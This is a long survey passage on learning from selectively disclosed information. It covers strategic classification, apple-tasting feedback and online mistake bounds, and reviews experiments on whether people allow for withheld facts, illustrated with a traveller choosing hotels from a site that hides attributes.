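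For language models, the main benefit may be learning to abstain. Deiseroth and colleagues trained models that answer questions from a supplied document. Merlin keeps the passages that support the answer, and Morgana hides them. *Bounding Hallucinations*, Parcalabescu's plain-language account of the project, gives the example of a buyer who reports a defect by signed letter 15 working days after finding it. The contract allows ten days and requires written notice. If Morgana hides the deadline, the model sees only the requirement for written notice. A careless model then answers that the notice is valid, while a well-trained one answers that the document doesn't settle the matter.

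The trained models gave wrong answers on Morgana's documents less often than the same models with only an instruction to abstain, by 25 to 60 percentage points. They also gave wrong answers less often than models with ordinary fine-tuning, by 2 to 50 points, with similar accuracy on the original documents. The training didn't require anyone to label unanswerable questions, because Morgana produces them. Parcalabescu also counts a correct answer to Morgana's document as a failure, since the model may have learned the answer in earlier training.

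Both selectors use a shortcut to find the important passages. A better search by Merlin could only raise the guarantee, but a better search by Morgana would find more mistakes and lower it, contrary to Parcalabescu's argument that improving the search could never do so.

### Coincidences in the training data

Morgana can expose a misleading clue only if it also occurs in the wrong class. If every cow in a collection stands on grass and every camel on sand, Morgana has no camel on grass to show. Grass then has a precision of 1, and Arthur can rely on it without penalty. Under the original definitions, the game therefore doesn't force a classifier to look at the animal, although Parcalabescu uses this example to argue that it teaches the classifier to do so. Requiring Arthur to abstain on the part of the image Morgana shows may not help either. If he relies on the grass, she hides it and shows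 him the cow, so he learns to abstain on cows.

Turan and colleagues tested such coincidences by training on CLEVR-Hans3 scenes in which, for example, large cubes in one class were always grey, then testing on scenes without the pattern. When the training data contained no exceptions, the accuracy of the classifier trained with the game fell by 5.2 percentage points, compared with 3.7 for an ordinary classifier using the same concepts. With 105 exceptions, about 1% of the training data, it fell by 2.3 points, compared with 4.3. On a second collection with seven classes, the game helped slightly even without exceptions, with a fall of 6.2 points compared with 7.4. In both collections, the game performed better relative to the ordinary classifier when the training data included a few exceptions that Morgana could show.

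## 2023 to 2026: learning when the experience itself has been selected

The user in the 2022 model has complete descriptions of a random sample of past items, knows what the system wants, and commits permanently to one rule. A real traveller learns mostly from hotels that a site presented to her and she then booked. Since 2023, researchers have studied several kinds of learning from such incomplete experience, but mostly for institutions whose applicants alter their records. Only some of their results hold for a site that hides attributes.

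### Learning only from what the site showed

Suppose hotels can have a courtyard, a bar or both. Each is pleasant alone, but a bar that opens onto a courtyard keeps guests awake. Of 100 hotels, 30 have only a courtyard and are good, 30 have only a bar and are good, and 40 have both and are bad. The site shows one attribute per hotel. The traveller records what it showed and how each hotel turned out. Each year she accepts hotels shown with a given attribute if most of the hotels shown with it the year before were good. Assume she also learns how the hotels she rejected turned out, perhaps from friends.

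| Her rule this year | What the site shows for hotels with both | Good hotels among those showing "courtyard" | Good hotels among those showing "bar" | Her errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accept only "bar" | bar | 30 of 30 | 30 of 70 | 70% |
| accept only "courtyard" | courtyard | 30 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 70% |
| accept either | either (here, half and half) | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 40% |

If she starts by accepting only "bar", she will see from her records that "courtyard" would have done better, and switch. The site then switches too, and a year later her records favor switching back. She alternates forever and is wrong about 70% of hotels. If she committed to accepting either attribute, she would be wrong about 40%, which is the best any rule can do when the site adapts. Her records are accurate, but they are a good guide only if the site keeps showing what it showed last year, in which case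 switching would have cut her errors to 30%.

Combining all years' records helps in this example. After two years, each attribute has appeared on 60 good hotels and 40 bad ones, so she accepts both attributes.

No amount of such data helps if the site never shows the attribute that matters. Suppose 60% of hotels have a pool and a quiet street and are good, while the other 40% have only the pool and are bad. If the site shows "pool" for all of them, most of the hotels in her records are good, so she books every hotel and is wrong 40% of the time. If she instead booked only hotels shown with "quiet street", the site would show it wherever it could, and she would be right every time. She could have worked this out from complete descriptions of past hotels.

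### When rejected hotels leave no trace

Usually the traveller finds out about a hotel only by staying there. Learning theorists call this one-sided or *apple tasting* feedback, since you have to bite an apple to know whether it is rotten. In the courtyard example, she would start by accepting "bar", find that most of those hotels were bad, and stop. She would have no record of any hotel that showed a courtyard. If she rejects whatever has no good record, she then rejects everything, so she gets no experience that could correct her and stays wrong about 60% of hotels.

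One-sided feedback makes learning harder even when nobody manipulates anything. In *Apple Tasting*, Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) studied learners whose class of rules contains a perfect one. With full feedback, the expected number of mistakes over T cases either stays below a fixed limit or grows in proportion to T. With one-sided feedback, it can also grow in proportion to √T. Researchers are still working on variants, such as the one in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), where the learner also chooses the order of the cases.

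*Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris, Podimata and Wu, 2023) added manipulation by letting each applicant alter their record by a distance of at most δ. The lender learns whether an applicant was a good risk only by lending to them. It accepts the first few applicants unconditionally, so they have no reason to alter their records, and those records are genuine. It then estimates a linear scoring rule and raises the pass mark by the most an applicant could gain through alteration. After that, it learns only from applicants who score strictly above the raised mark. Applicants alter their records only enough to reach the mark, so records that score above it must be genuine too.

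Harris and colleagues measure *regret*, the reward the lender loses compared with the best rule for honest applicants. If the T applicants arrive at random and are varied enough, regret grows roughly like √T, so the average loss per applicant shrinks towards zero. But the bound contains the factor 1/(1 − δ)^(d/2), where d is the number of features. With δ at one half and 20 features, this factor is about 1,000. A lender that accepts everyone for an initial period and then fixes its rule avoids the factor, but its regret grows like d × T^(2/3). If an adversary chooses the applicants, the bound rises to about T^((d+1)/(d+2)), which for 20 features grows almost in proportion to T.

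These bounds don't apply to hidden attributes. In the courtyard example, the best rule for full descriptions makes no mistakes, while the traveller is wrong at least 40% of the time, so her regret by this measure grows in proportion to T however she learns. Raising the pass mark works for the lender because every applicant can alter their features by the same maximum amount, but hiding a bar doesn't move a hotel a fixed distance along any scale.

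Accepting everything for a while still works, but now because the traveller sees each hotel when she gets there. It doesn't make the site reveal more, since the site then has no reason to prefer one photograph to another and may not have room for all of them. But if she notes all of each hotel's attributes, her stays become the kind of sample the 2022 model assumes. By the earlier calculation, she needs about 340 stays to learn an order-1 rule with 20 attributes, and if half of all hotels are bad, about 170 of those stays will be bad.

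If her taste is realizable, she can use a less demanding method that follows from the elimination argument of 1984. She starts by accepting all 20 attributes and removes one whenever a hotel that showed it turns out to be bad. Like the original method, this never rejects a good hotel. Each bad stay removes at least one attribute, so she has at most 20 bad stays in her life, or 190 if she uses pairs. She needs neither full descriptions nor news of the hotels she rejected. The 2022 algorithm wouldn't work here, because a traveller who started it with no experience would reject everything and never learn.

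Striking off attributes fails when the taste is not realizable. In the courtyard example, she would soon delete both attributes and again be wrong about 60% of hotels. She can instead try each rule for a while and score it by the number of good stays minus the number of bad ones. A rule's accuracy is the overall share of bad hotels, plus the share of hotels that are good and accepted, minus the share that are bad and accepted. The first term is the same for every rule, so she can rank the rules without knowing how the rejected hotels turned out. Per 100 hotels, the rule that accepts either attribute scores 20, the rule that rejects everything scores 0, and each rule that accepts only one attribute scores −10. She can test four rules this way, but 2^190 would be too many.

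### Counting every mistake

So far the hotels have arrived at random. *Online* learning theory drops this assumption as well and counts the mistakes a learner makes when cases arrive in the worst possible order. Without manipulation, the standard method is halving, in which the learner follows the majority of the rules that have not yet made a mistake. Each time she is wrong, at least half of those rules are eliminated, so with 20 rules she makes at most four mistakes.

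Ahmadi, Blum and Yang proved in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) that halving can fail forever when applicants adapt. Their example also works with hotels. Suppose the traveller knows that exactly one of 20 attributes makes a hotel good, but not which one, and the site shows her one attribute per hotel. Only one of the 20 candidate rules accepts any given attribute, so if she follows the majority, she rejects every hotel. This is a mistake when a hotel has all 20 attributes. Such a hotel is good under every candidate rule, so her mistake doesn't eliminate any of them, and she will repeat it each day the hotel appears.

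Ahmadi and colleagues fix this by lowering the threshold for acceptance. Let Δ be the largest number of other records that any applicant could present, and |H| the number of rules. If the learner accepts a record whenever at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the surviving rules accept it, she makes at most (Δ + 2) ln |H| mistakes. They prove that no method without randomness can guarantee fewer than Δ − 1 mistakes. If no rule in the class is perfect and the best one makes OPT mistakes, their bound is e(Δ + 2)(ln |H| + OPT).

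The lower bound has a direct counterpart for hidden attributes. Whenever the traveller accepts some attribute, a bad hotel with only that attribute can arrive, so she makes a mistake and eliminates at most one candidate. If she accepts nothing, a hotel with every attribute can arrive, and she wrongly rejects it. For any traveller who doesn't randomise, some order of hotels therefore leads to 19 mistakes instead of four. Starting with all 20 attributes and striking them off never leads to more than 19, so it is the best method without randomisation for this taste.

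The method of Ahmadi and colleagues is harder to transfer because it requires the learner to know an applicant's true record after wrongly rejecting them. In their model she does, because applicants who can't get in don't change their records. But a site with room for only one attribute has to hide the rest, even when it expects a rejection. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), Shao, Xie and Yang examined what happens if rejected applicants can present any record open to them. The worst-case number of mistakes for learners who don't randomise can then rise by a factor of k_in, the largest number of true records that could lead to the same presented one. With 20 attributes, 524,288 kinds of hotel can show "pool". A bound multiplied by that number is too large to be useful to the traveller, and far too pessimistic for a taste she can learn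 with 20 bad stays.

Randomness can help the learner if she reveals which rule she has drawn before the other side responds. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) gives a simple method for a class that contains a perfect rule. The learner usually picks at random from the rules not yet eliminated, but occasionally she accepts everyone, sees the true record, and eliminates every rule that would have misjudged it. If many of the remaining rules would have been wrong, accepting everyone eliminates many, and if few would have been, a randomly chosen one is probably right. The expected number of mistakes is on the order of √(T ln |H|).

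This method suits a traveller who sees everything about a hotel once she has stayed there, because it learns only from rounds in which she accepts a hotel regardless of what she is shown. With 20 attributes, a million possible lists and 1,000 hotels, she would do this about 12% of the time.

Hutton and colleagues also proved that randomness stops helping in the long run. Every learner, even a randomized one, can be forced to make at least on the order of min(√(TL), LΔ) mistakes, where L is the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes that a worst-case sequence can force without manipulation. When no rule is perfect, they achieve regret on the order of √(T ln |H|), the same rate as without manipulation, but a learner can reach that rate only by sometimes using rules from outside the class. Ahmadi and colleagues had earlier achieved regret of about T^(3/4) against an adversary that adapts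 to the learner.

### When the system's options or aims are unknown

All these methods assume that the learner knows which records each applicant could present. Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, measured how much this knowledge helps. If each applicant has at most k alternatives and the rules have VC dimension d, learning a rule with error at most ε from random applicants takes roughly (d log k)/ε examples when a perfect rule exists. In the online setting, the factor log k becomes k for learners who don't randomise.

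These results apply directly to the college applicants, who can withhold features or show everything. With 15 features, an applicant has 32,767 ways to withhold at least one. Learning from a random sample takes about 15 times as many examples, which is tolerable. But the worst-case number of mistakes in online learning becomes tens of thousands of times larger.

When the learner doesn't know which alternatives applicants have, Cohen and colleagues assume that the correct description is in a known collection G of possibilities. During training, the learner sees an applicant's true record, accepts every record except that one, and watches which alternative the applicant picks. She then looks for a possibility in G that allows every move she has seen, together with a rule that fits the sample. If several pairs qualify, she chooses the one that gives applicants the fewest alternatives, because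 a possibility that allowed every conceivable move would always fit. This method requires roughly (k log |G|)/ε more examples and assumes that applicants choose at random among the alternatives that would get them accepted.

Learning is harder without such a collection. According to Hutton and colleagues, *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (2023) proves that the number of mistakes may have to grow in proportion to the number of rules. Lechner, Urner and Ben-David also studied unknown manipulation in 2023, but their measure of error, as Cohen and colleagues note, penalises manipulation even when the decision is correct. That measure would suit a booking site poorly, because the site has to omit some facts about most hotels.

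The traveller knows more than these learners, because the site can show any true attributes within its limits. If she must guess the upper limit k2, a low guess is safer, because she will never book if she demands more attributes than the site can show, though she would notice that no page shows that many. With altered records, a high guess is safe. Ahmadi and colleagues proved that a learner who overestimates how many options applicants have keeps the same form of guarantee, with a larger Δ.

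*Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) studies a sender who can drop observations and a receiver who also doesn't know how many there were. Suppose 80% of a good hotel's reviews are favourable, but only 40% of a bad hotel's. A bad hotel with 100 reviews can hide 50 of its 60 unfavourable ones and look exactly like a good hotel with 50 reviews.

Order-k rules give the traveller partial protection if she has misjudged the site's aims. Whatever its aims, a site that shows only true attributes can't make her accept a hotel that has none of the rule's listed combinations of attributes, but it can make her miss good hotels. For example, if the site earns a higher commission from the hotel next door, it may leave out the sea view she was looking for.

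The system may not know the user's aims either. *Learning How to Strategically Disclose Information* (Velicheti, Bastopcu and colleagues, 2024) considers a sender who meets a receiver of an unknown type in each round and commits to a way of signalling. With full feedback, the sender's regret over T rounds grows only like √T, at least for the bell-shaped uncertainty and quadratic losses of the paper's main model. In the long run, such a sender therefore loses little per round by not knowing its audience.

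A user might exploit this ignorance by controlling what the system learns about her. *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a user who sends a system data that it can't verify, after which the system chooses a setting for its model. Her preferred setting differs from the system's by a fixed amount b. If the system's preferred setting is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, her report can influence the choice only if b is below 1/4. With a larger gap, she would always want to push the setting up, so the system ignores her. The analysis assumes that each side knows the other's aims. It also concerns claims made without proof, so it doesn't extend to a site that can hide true facts but can't state false ones.

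### When both sides keep adapting

When the traveller refits each year, her error rate depends on how quickly the site responds. In the courtyard example, she misjudges 70% of hotels if the site adjusts at once. If it adjusts a year late, her error rate alternates between 70% and 30%, averaging 50%. If it never adjusts, her error rate settles at 30%.

A traveller who knew the site was a year behind could exploit the delay by switching between "bar" and "courtyard" every year. She would then always accept the attribute the site was not using to promote the bad hotels. She would be wrong about only 30% of hotels, which is fewer than she would get wrong with any fixed rule if the site responded at once.

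This advantage depends on knowing exactly how the site lags. Shao and colleagues studied institutions that conceal their current rule, so that applicants respond to a weighted average of past rules, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one that replaced it. In the worst case, even when a perfect rule exists, concealment multiplies the mistakes of an institution that doesn't randomise by 1/(1 − γ) or k_in, depending on the circumstances. If γ is 0.9, the first factor is 10.

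Zrnic and colleagues showed that whichever side adapts more slowly becomes the leader, so the faster side can set the order of play by choosing how often to update. They also found that both sides can prefer the same order. For example, when an institution uses logistic regression and applicants want high scores, both do better if the applicants lead.

That theorem doesn't cover hidden attributes, but both sides can still agree on who should lead. Suppose 20% of hotels have only a courtyard and 20% have only a bar, and all of these are good. The other 60% have both and are bad. If the traveller leads, she does best to reject everything, so she is right 60% of the time and the site gets no bookings. If the site leads, it can show "bar" for just under a third of the hotels with both and "courtyard" for the rest of them. Just over half the hotels shown with "bar" are then good, so she accepts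 those. The site gets bookings for almost 40% of hotels, and she is right slightly more than 60% of the time.

The opposite holds in the example of the hotels with a pool and a quiet street. If the traveller leads by insisting on "quiet street", she is always right and books 60% of hotels. If the site leads by showing only pools, it gets a booking every time, and she is right 60% of the time.

A user who simply learns from results may give the lead to the system without meaning to. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, consider a sender who can't commit and a receiver who learns from experience how to respond to each signal. The receiver has *no regret* if, in the long run, no fixed way of responding to the signals would have earned her noticeably more per round. Let U* be the average payoff the sender could get by committing to a strategy in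 front of a perfectly rational receiver, and Reg(T) the receiver's total regret after T rounds. By using one strategy throughout, the sender can get at least

U* − O(√(Reg(T)/T)).

Standard methods keep Reg(T) to about √T, so this shortfall shrinks like 1/T^(1/4). The sender gets nearly everything that commitment would have brought.

Whether the sender can get more than U* depends on how the receiver learns. She has *no swap regret* if she also couldn't have gained by replacing one response with another every time she gave it after a particular signal. With SReg(T) for her total swap regret, the sender then gets at most

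U* + O(SReg(T)/T),

even if the sender knows her learning method and keeps changing strategy. For standard methods, this excess shrinks like 1/√T.

Without that stronger property, a sender can exploit the receiver's memory. In Lin and Chen's example, there are two equally likely states, A and B. The receiver can choose an action suited to A, an action suited to B, or a safe one, and she favours whatever would have earned her the most after the same signal in the past. The sender gains only when she plays safe in state B. For the first half of the game, signal 1 means A and signal 2 means B, and then the sender swaps them. After signal 1, the receiver soon abandons the action for A, which had earned her very little. But the action for B still has a bad record after that signal, so she plays safe, just as the sender wants. The sender averages about 1/2 per round, although U* is 0. (The printed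 payoffs include a loss of 2 in the second half, after signal 2, that would cancel this gain. The proof takes that payoff to be 0, and with this value the example works.)

This trick works only on a receiver with at least three actions. The traveller can only accept or reject, so changing every acceptance of "pool" to a rejection is the same as always rejecting "pool". So if she keeps her regret low for each representation separately, her swap regret is also low, and the upper bound protects her.

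That bound also covers a site that can show only true attributes, since the site has fewer strategies than Lin and Chen's sender. The lower bound doesn't apply to the site, because the sender's best strategy may need signals that a hotel can't show. In the example where 60% of hotels have both a courtyard and a bar, a site that could attach any label to any hotel could win bookings for almost 80% of them by recommending all the good hotels and slightly fewer bad ones. A site limited to true attributes can't get more than 40%.

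## 2020 to 2026: experiments on whether people allow for what is withheld

The models so far describe how a user should treat what the system leaves out, but people may treat it differently. Several experiments since 2020 help show whether people behave more like the naive, the agnostic or the strategic user.

### Hiding a single number

In the five-grade example, sellers end up revealing everything because buyers assume the worst about silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports the simplest test, which used a similar game. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what senders withheld unless they got repeated feedback. How much a sender withheld depended strongly on how she expected receivers to react, and senders' expectations were accurate on average.

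*Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) built on this design. The sender draws a number from 1 to 5 and either shows it or stays silent, and the receiver then guesses it. The sender earns more from a higher guess and the receiver from a more accurate one. Senders revealed 57.2% of all numbers but only 16.5% of the 1s and 2s. If all five numbers came up equally often, nearly four in five of the hidden numbers were 1s or 2s. Yet receivers who saw nothing guessed close to 3, the average of all five numbers, as a naive buyer would.

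In the main treatment, the sender drew two numbers and could show both, one or neither. This is closer to the case of a hotel with several attributes. Farina and Leccese compare it to a firm that sells in Boston and New York but tells investors only about New York. They expected receivers to be more suspicious when they could see that something was missing. In theory, a sender who shows only one of the two numbers must be hiding a 1.

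Senders behaved as if receivers would notice that a number was missing, and revealed 33.4% of the 1s and 2s. When Farina and Leccese paid them for accurate predictions, senders said they expected more scepticism, particularly if they showed only one number. But receivers still guessed close to 3 for a hidden number. They saw more of the low numbers only because senders overestimated how sceptical receivers would be.

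### Showing the best of many

A sender with one number can only show it or hide it, but a site with fifty photographs can also choose among the good ones. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) compared hiding with choosing in an experiment with 414 students in New York. In each round, an urn was equally likely to be red or yellow, and it held balls marked A, B, C or D. In the red urn, 45% of the balls were As and 10% were Ds. In the yellow urn, 10% were As and 45% were Ds.

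The sender saw the urn's colour and some balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver at most one or at most three of them. The receiver knew how many balls the sender had, and stated the chance that the urn was red. The sender earned one point for each percentage point of that answer, while the receiver's chance of winning 100 points rose with the answer's accuracy. A hundred points were worth $1.20 to senders and $0.90 to receivers. Participants earned about $30 on average, including $10 for turning up. They kept the same role for 30 rounds and changed partners every round.

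How much a display reveals about the urn depends on how many balls the sender can choose from. A sender with ten balls can show three As 90% of the time if the urn is red but only 7% of the time if it is yellow, so three As are strong evidence of red. A sender with 50 balls can almost always show three As if the urn is red and can do so 89% of the time if it is yellow, so three As are very weak evidence of red.

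Receivers became more sceptical when senders had more to choose from. When they saw a single A and knew it was the sender's only ball, they put the chance of red at 82% on average, which is correct if senders always show an A. When the sender had 50 balls, they put it at 64%, but the right answer would have been 50% if every sender had shown the best ball available. For displays with equally good letters, receivers lowered their answers by about two-thirds to four-fifths of the amount that senders' actual behaviour warranted.

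The table shows how many percentage points receivers' answers were above the best possible answer in the last 15 rounds. The last column is blank for senders with balls to spare because very few of them showed nothing.

| Most balls the sender could show | Balls the sender had | Share of places senders filled | Overestimate, all displays | Overestimate, every place filled | Overestimate, nothing shown |
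|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 66% | 6.6 | 5.0 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 11.7 | 11.6 | – |
| 1 | 50 | 100% | 10.0 | 10.1 | – |
| 3 | 3 | 63% | 5.2 | −3.3 | 14.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 95% | 5.3 | 4.7 | – |
| 3 | 50 | 97% | 12.1 | 11.3 | – |

Receivers did fairly well when they saw every ball the sender had. They made larger mistakes when the sender showed nothing, and about equally large ones when they saw only the best few of many balls. The −3.3 and 4.7 are within the range of chance. Senders with many balls almost always show some, so showing only the best balls harms receivers more overall than showing none.

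On average, receivers weren't agnostic, since a letter one grade better raised their answer by about 15 points when one ball was on display. They weren't wholly naive either, since a naive receiver would have answered 82% to a single A however many balls the sender had. Farina and colleagues show that a fixed mixture of strategic and naive receivers would produce the pattern in the table. Cao and Sun similarly take these results, and those of Jin and colleagues, as evidence that receivers are sceptical, but not sceptical enough.

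One possible remedy is for a regulator to require a site to fill every place on the page, which in the 2022 model means raising k1 to k2. Senders with 10 or 50 balls already filled at least 95% of the places (third column), so the rule would change little for them. For senders with only one ball, Farina and colleagues simulated compulsory disclosure. The correlation between the urn's colour and receivers' answers stayed at 0.32, or rose to 0.34 on the assumption that receivers read compulsory evidence correctly on average.

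The rule had so little effect partly because some senders were honest in what they withheld. In every treatment, a minority showed their best balls when the urn was red but often showed poor ones or none when it was yellow. Farina and colleagues call these senders *deception-averse*. With 50 balls and three places, they made up 17% of senders and earned about 51 points a round, compared with 65 for senders who always showed their best.

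These scruples partly justified receivers' optimism. Software that selects facts purely to win bookings has no such scruples. If receivers reacted to it as they did to fellow students, their answer of 64% to a single A would be 14 points too high. But they might well be warier of a company.

### When nobody is trying to persuade

Receivers could fail to allow for withheld facts because they misjudge the sender's motives, or because they don't think about what is missing. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, separated these explanations by replacing the sender with a computer that followed a known rule.

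The computer draws six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and the participant estimates their average. She earns more the more accurate her estimate is. She first sees one number and guesses whether the average is above or below 100. The computer then shows her all the remaining numbers on the side she guessed. If there are fewer than three of these, it adds others at random. Participants must answer questions about this rule correctly before starting.

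Suppose a participant's first number is 130, so she guesses "above", and the computer then shows her 110, 130 and 150. The four visible numbers average 130. But the two hidden numbers must be below 100, so each is 70 on average, and the best estimate of the average of all six is 110. A control group saw the same information with a 70 or a 130 on the screen in place of each hidden number, so they had nothing left to infer.

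Participants who had to infer the hidden numbers gave estimates that leaned towards their first number. Among those who answered consistently, 87% made either exactly the right correction or none. An average that looks like mild scepticism can therefore come from two very different groups, which fits the mixture that Farina and colleagues propose.

Enke then tested whether the correction was too difficult. In one variation, the computer showed four numbers at random and hid four others, so participants only had to count each hidden number as 100. Many still averaged only the numbers on the screen.

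In another pair of treatments, if a participant had guessed "above", every hidden number was 70. The high numbers were all 130 in one treatment and ranged from 104 to 150 in the other. The correction was equally easy in both, but participants neglected it more often when the visible numbers were harder to work with, even though they spent longer on the task. Reducing the draws from six to two made neglect less common. An on-screen reminder about the numbers they couldn't see cut neglect by about half, so apparently many participants hadn't thought of the hidden numbers.

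### When weak evidence backfires

When people think about what is missing, a mildly favourable fact can count against the person who shows it. For example, if a hotel's best photograph shows a kettle, the hotel probably has no pool. Psychologists call this the *weak evidence effect*. In *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* (2022), Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins tested whether this effect depends on what people expect from the speaker.

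In Barnett and colleagues' Stick Contest, two contestants can see five sticks, each between one and nine inches long. One contestant wins if a judge decides that the average length is above five inches, and the other wins if the judge decides it is below. Each may show the judge one stick. The researchers first asked participants which stick each contestant would show from an example set of 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches. Participants then judged a new set, moving a slider between 0 and 100 after seeing a stick. The researchers recruited 804 people online at $1.40 each, and 723 passed the checks.

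About two-thirds of participants expected contestants to show their strongest stick. When the contestant who wanted "longer" showed only a six-inch stick, or the rival showed a four-inch one, these participants' average belief in that contestant's case fell from the neutral 50 to 34.7. The average for the other third, who didn't expect the strongest stick, was 50.1.

The suspicious group's estimates moved in the right direction, but much too little. If all lengths are equally likely and the contestant shows the longest stick, and that stick is six inches, the chance that the average is above five inches is only about 4%. A judge who thought the contestant had picked the stick at random should put the chance at about 58%.

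Barnett and colleagues didn't control what people expected, so the two groups may also have differed in attention or motivation. Everyone answered the question about contestants first, which may have prompted them to think about selection. Enke's reminder suggests such a prompt can matter.

### What experience changes

The main result of the Stick Contest measures a first reaction, because each person made one judgement before learning from any outcome. Experience seems to help a great deal in the simplest disclosure games. Farina and Leccese report that receivers' mistakes tended to disappear when Jin and colleagues' game was played with feedback, as they had in experiments from 1989 and 1991.

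The urn experiment is less encouraging. After every round, participants saw the urn's colour and all the balls the sender had held. In many treatments receivers grew more sceptical during the session, but they still overestimated in the second half, which is the half the table reports. Enke's result also persisted despite some feedback.

The kind of feedback may explain the difference. When a sender hides a single number, the receiver later learns that it was a 1 or a 2, so she can easily see that senders hide low numbers. The colour of an urn is much noisier feedback. A receiver who puts the chance of red at 64% when it is 50% will see about two fewer red urns in 15 rounds than she expected, which could easily be chance. She could have learned faster from the balls, since a sender with 50 of them almost always has an A.

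Other people's experience can also mislead, even when no interested party hides anything. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) studied an investment game in which players learn from others' outcomes, and found strong evidence that players neglect selection. The bias grew worse when the others were more sophisticated. The same could happen with hotel reviews. If half of all hotels are good but experienced travellers pick good ones 80% of the time, a newcomer who reads only their reviews may conclude that 80% of hotels are good. The better the experienced travellers choose, the more she overrates a hotel picked at random.

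### A selector that means well

A system can also withhold information for the user's benefit. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, built one that decides when to show a person the prediction of a machine learning model. For a case x, let r0(x) be the chance that people err without the prediction and r1(x) the chance that they err with it. The value of showing it is

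VoI(x) = r0(x) − r1(x).

If there is a limit on how often the system may help, the best policy is to show the prediction in the cases where this value is positive and largest. No one can judge a case for the first time both with and without help, so the system learns from records in which some people judged a case with help and others judged the same case without it.

Withholding information can help people even when it is readily available. In existing data on people sorting genuine emails from fraudulent ones, accuracy was about 79% without predictions and 76% when people always saw them. A learned policy for choosing when to show predictions reached about 81% when it could show them for 30% of emails.

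Giacchetta and colleagues then tested the system on 545 people, each of whom judged 20 emails or 20 blurred images. In one condition, the system chose when to show a prediction. In the other, people asked for predictions themselves, up to 6 or 14 times.

| Task | Who chose when to show help | Correct answers | Help followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | system | 82% | 85% |
| Emails | participant | 83% | 96% |
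| Images | system | 80% | 91% |
| Images | participant | 77% | 93% |

The system's choices led to better answers on images but made no significant difference on emails. With emails, people followed unrequested help significantly less often, while the difference for images could be due to chance. If participants had always followed the email predictions the system showed them, they would have been right 85% of the time instead of 82%.

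Giacchetta and colleagues cite psychological evidence suggesting that people distrust help they didn't ask for, but they say their studies weren't designed to establish a cause. The 96% covers only the cases in which people chose to ask. A simpler possible explanation is that people who ask for help are probably unsure and ready to take it, whereas people who get it unasked may already have made up their minds.

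The benevolent system in the 2022 model has a harder task because it must choose which true attributes to show. This one chooses only whether to show a single piece of advice, which may be wrong. Even so, a well-intentioned selector can help users less if they discount what it shows them.

### From urns to hotels

Nair and colleagues' naive user treats the attributes on the page as the whole item. The experiments are evidence of a slightly different mistake, in which participants neglect selection and treat what they see as typical of the rest. In Glazer and Rubinstein's five-feature example, Nair and colleagues' user rejects every hotel, while someone who neglects selection is overconfident and books.

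These experiments also test only half of what a strategic user does, because receivers in the disclosure games interpreted a display after seeing it and never announced a rule to which the sender could respond. Many participants knew things a traveller doesn't, such as the mix of balls in each urn and how many balls the sender had. Enke's results suggest that people neglect withheld facts more when they have more to process, so a page full of hotel features might increase the neglect. Feedback was far better in the urn game than on a booking site, where the traveller never finds out about the hotels she rejects.

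A traveller, on the other hand, only has to accept or reject a hotel. If she books whenever a hotel seems more likely to be good than bad, overrating every hotel's chance of being good by ten points changes her decision only when the true chance is between 40% and 50%. In the urn game, the same error makes nearly every guess less accurate.

A list of combinations could also spare her the step that people find hardest, which is thinking about what is missing from each page. She would still have to learn the list and keep to it when a page without any listed combination looks tempting, which none of these experiments asked anyone to do.
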